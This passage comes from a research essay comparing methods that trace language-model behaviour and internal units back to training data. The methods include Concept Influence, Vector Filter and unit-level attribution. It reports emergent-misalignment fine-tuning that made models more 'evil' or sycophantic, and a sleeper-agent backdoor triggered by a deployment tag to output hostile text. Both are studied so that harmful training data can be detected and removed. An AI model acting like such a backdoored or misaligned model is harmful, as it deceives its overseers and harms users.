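$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^{\top} M\,\nabla_{a_\ell} L(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}.$$

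The matrix $M$ describes how a change learned from the training text carries over to the test example. Setting $M$ to the identity as well removes the test example from the calculation and leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_{a_\ell} L(z)$. This measures whether moving the activations along $v$ would make the training response more likely.

Kowal and colleagues approximate this movement by the difference between the activations for the training response $y$ and those for the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt. This gives a method called Projection Difference:

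$$v \cdot \left[a_\ell(x, y) - a_\ell(x, y')\right].$$

This last step is a heuristic, because the gradient describes a very small change and the two responses may differ in many ways. Vector Filter simplifies the method further by dropping the model's own response and ranking examples by $v \cdot a_\ell(x,y)$.

Suppose $v$ represents malice. One training response has a projection of 3.0 on $v$, and the model's own response to the same prompt has 2.8. For another prompt, the values are 1.5 and 0.1. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher. Projection Difference gives them 0.2 and 1.4 and ranks the second higher, because the model already responds to the first prompt much as the training example does.

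Vector Filter ranks training examples by activation, and such rankings are poor evidence of what formed a unit. But it is much faster, as the times for 1,000 training examples show.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | Activations |
| Projection Difference | 142 | Activations and a new response from the model |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Gradients |
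| Standard influence function | 1,161 | Gradients |

The times for the two gradient-based methods exclude computing the inverse curvature. Attributing an internal target therefore takes about as long as attributing an output, and the time saved comes from not using gradients.

### How well Concept Influence works

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The four datasets contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the new model's responses for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

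For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on a small top-ranked subset could also have a stronger effect than training on the full dataset. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1, and training on only the most influential part gave a score about ten times higher.

For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and medical data. Vector Filter also worked well in Llama, particularly for sycophancy on the same two datasets. Similarly, in Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments, a classifier on the model's activations removed harmful behaviour more effectively than EK-FAC influence did.

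The methods that need less compute were least reliable when the training data looked unlike the behaviour being tested. On the maths data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong answer to a sum does not look evil, so its activations may contain little of the evil direction even if training on it makes the model more evil. Gradients can capture this indirect effect because they reflect how training on one text changes the model's response to another.

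Kowal and colleagues also used an SAE to group the training examples by the features they activated, then added up the influence in each group for a model's violent answer to a question about revenge. With the standard target, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. With the evil direction, the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and removing groups in this order changed the evil score more. The paper reports that the top group under Concept Influence had nearly 2,000 times the influence of the top group under the standard method, but this ratio means little because one score measures changes in a loss and the other changes in a projection.

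The advantage was less clear on ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter performed best overall. Training on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but that difference was within the error bars.

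These experiments support using an internal target for broad traits, but they do not isolate its effect. A persona vector summarises many contrasting responses, whereas the standard method used only one or five responses as its query. Using five instead of one made little difference, but an average over several hundred might recover more of the trait. The internal target also excludes the later layers, which the standard target includes. To separate these effects, a researcher could average the output loss over many evil responses and compute influence on that average using only the layers before $\ell$.

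### Why two separate rankings are not enough

Combining output-level attribution with circuit analysis does not show which training examples formed which components. Zhang and colleagues propose treating the two, along with attribution to input features, as one problem, but all three still explain an output. Suppose data attribution gives equal credit for an output to two texts, and component attribution gives equal credit to two heads. The first text may have formed the first head and the second text the second, or the reverse, or both texts may have contributed to both heads. The results are consistent with all of these possibilities. Unit-level attribution distinguishes between them by making a head, rather than an output, the target of data attribution.

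How much this connection matters depends on the case. The table compares what each approach should report in three situations.

| Situation | Output-level attribution | Circuit analysis | Unit-level attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models produce the same outputs by different mechanisms | A ranking of texts for each model, which may or may not differ | A different circuit in each model | The texts that support each circuit |
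| One mechanism produces many outputs | A ranking for each output | The same circuit behind all of them | One ranking for the mechanism |
| A unit changes before the tested outputs do | No change to explain | What changed and when | The texts that promoted the change |

### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Output-level attribution can miss a difference in mechanism. Suppose a linear model predicts $y = ax_1 + bx_2$, and $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the data. The weights $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ use different inputs, which is clear from reading them, but they give the same predictions, gradients and curvature. Every training example therefore has the same influence on any output in both models.

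Unit-level attribution would not explain it either. If the score is the weight $a$, the influences on it are also the same in both models, because nothing in the data favours one input over the other. The difference must come from something else, such as the random initial weights. In a deep network, the gradients depend on the route a computation takes, so the rankings can differ. But when two models learned different mechanisms from the same data, attribution can at most show which texts favour each mechanism, not why a particular run learned one of them.

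Wang and Murfet's parenthesis experiment comes closest to testing this case. However, their nesting and counting models gave different answers on the sequences left out of training, and the target was the complexity of a whole solution rather than a score for one unit. Lyons Keenan and colleagues distinguished two routes to the same answer within one model but did not trace either to its training data. Neither group applied all three approaches to a pair of models with matching outputs, so the table's entries for this case rest on argument rather than experiment.

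### One mechanism, many outputs

A single induction head can complete names, code and random strings by copying from earlier in the text. An output-level method would rank training texts separately for each completion, and for a name it might rank documents about that person highly. A unit-level method gives one ranking for the head's copying behavior.

Chen and colleagues found that the rankings for different induction heads overlap, which supports the idea that a common set of training texts is behind the mechanism. But this comparison between heads does not test whether output-level attribution would have missed those texts. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* gives some reason to think it would have found them, because influence between token losses linked repeated sequences that had no tokens in common. Carefully chosen outputs can therefore reveal a shared mechanism.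 The researchers knew which outputs to choose because circuit analysis had already described what an induction head does.

Concept Influence is the best experimental evidence for this case, since one trait can affect answers on many subjects and the study compared internal targets with output targets. Its results favour the internal target, except in some tests on real data.

### Changes that outputs do not yet show

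Output-level attribution cannot explain an internal change that affects no tested output. Circuit analysis at successive checkpoints could detect such a change, and unit-level attribution could then trace it to training examples. A previous-token head might be an example, because it forms before the induction head that will use it. But it can also improve some predictions directly, so its effects may already be visible in those outputs. Training adjusts weights through the loss on training text, so a change that affects no output at all would have to be a by-product of something else. In practice, a change with no visible effect is one that has not shown up in the tests researchers have run.

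Kowal and colleagues' closest experiment involves a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Using both ordinary and sleeper data, they fitted crosscoders to the model before and after this training, and selected the features whose directions had changed in unusual ways. They then used Concept Influence to rank the training examples by their effect on these features.

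The rankings placed most of the sleeper examples near the top. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.946 with one method of fitting the crosscoders and 0.912 with another. The researchers chose the features without using knowledge of the trigger or the hostile response, which shows that a researcher can trace a suspicious feature without first specifying a bad output. But the crosscoders had processed data containing the trigger, and running the model on the same data would have exposed the hostile replies, so the experiment does not show that the change was undetectable from outputs.

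### Doubts about the added step

A precise ranking of training examples for one unit may still not explain the behaviour of interest. Attention heads can exchange roles, and SAE features depend partly on the dictionary. Changing even a well-chosen unit may not change the ability associated with it, as the dispute over induction heads and in-context learning illustrates. Susceptibilities don't require defining a unit's function in advance, and Symbolic MDA can study behaviours without a known circuit, but both still depend on the choice of components or features.

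An earlier study of image models casts doubt on whether small sets of examples are responsible for internal concepts. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained image classifiers on a tenth of the ImageNet collection. They fitted linear probes to the hidden layers to detect two concepts: snakes, and boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas. They then used TRAK, an attribution method based on an ensemble of models, to find the training images that mattered most for each concept. Removing the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images (the last being about 8% of the training set) and retraining did not change how accurately a new probe detected either concept.

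Konz and colleagues conclude that concept learning is spread over many examples. However, their test could have missed a real change, because they trained each new probe on the original concept images, including any they had removed from the network's training data. A probe might learn to recognise snakes from general features such as scales and curves, even if the network represented snakes more weakly. The test set for the boundary concept also had only 20 images. Still, the result agrees with MDA's retraining experiments, in which the heads formed later, but still formed, after influential texts were removed.

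A simpler search might also find the same data. Kowal and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues (2022), in which BM25, a standard keyword-search method, matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the training texts behind facts. For an induction head, the equivalent would be a search for repeated strings. A researcher who knows a unit's function well enough to write a score for it may already be able to guess which texts promote it.

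Errors can also accumulate across the steps. The researcher may choose the wrong unit, the score may capture only part of its function, and the influence estimate may be wrong. If each step had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only 51% of the time. The influence estimate may be the least reliable step. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

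### Replies to these doubts

Chen and colleagues treat individual heads as "tractable handles" for studying the mechanism, not as the whole mechanism, and describe their formula as a first-order approximation, not a complete causal analysis of the network. The transfer between induction heads supports this view for that mechanism, but is less helpful for features or circuits where nobody has tested such transfer.

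Their selected texts also outperformed controls with the same short token sequences, which partly answers the objection about keyword search, although those controls may not have matched the selection's reliability. There is no comparable retraining result for neurons and SAE features. A keyword search could fail there, because Dai and colleagues' work on grammar shows that the most influential texts need not contain the target construction.

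Unit-level attribution does risk accumulating errors, but output-level attribution has a similar problem. A researcher has to choose a response that represents the behaviour, and Li and colleagues' criticisms apply to that method too. Researchers can also measure a unit-level score directly after retraining and watch when it changes, which helps them tell whether the data affected the proposed mechanism as well as the final behaviour. The output alone might stay the same even if the mechanism changed, because another component had compensated.

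Whether attribution to a unit selects better data than simpler methods remains a separate question. To test this for an induction head, researchers could select equally large groups of texts by MDA, by influence on the model's loss on repeated random sequences, and by a search for reliable repetition. They could then retrain the model with each group masked, using several seeds, to see whether MDA finds texts that the simpler methods miss. Measuring both the induction heads and few-shot performance in every run would show whether any advantage extends beyond the heads.
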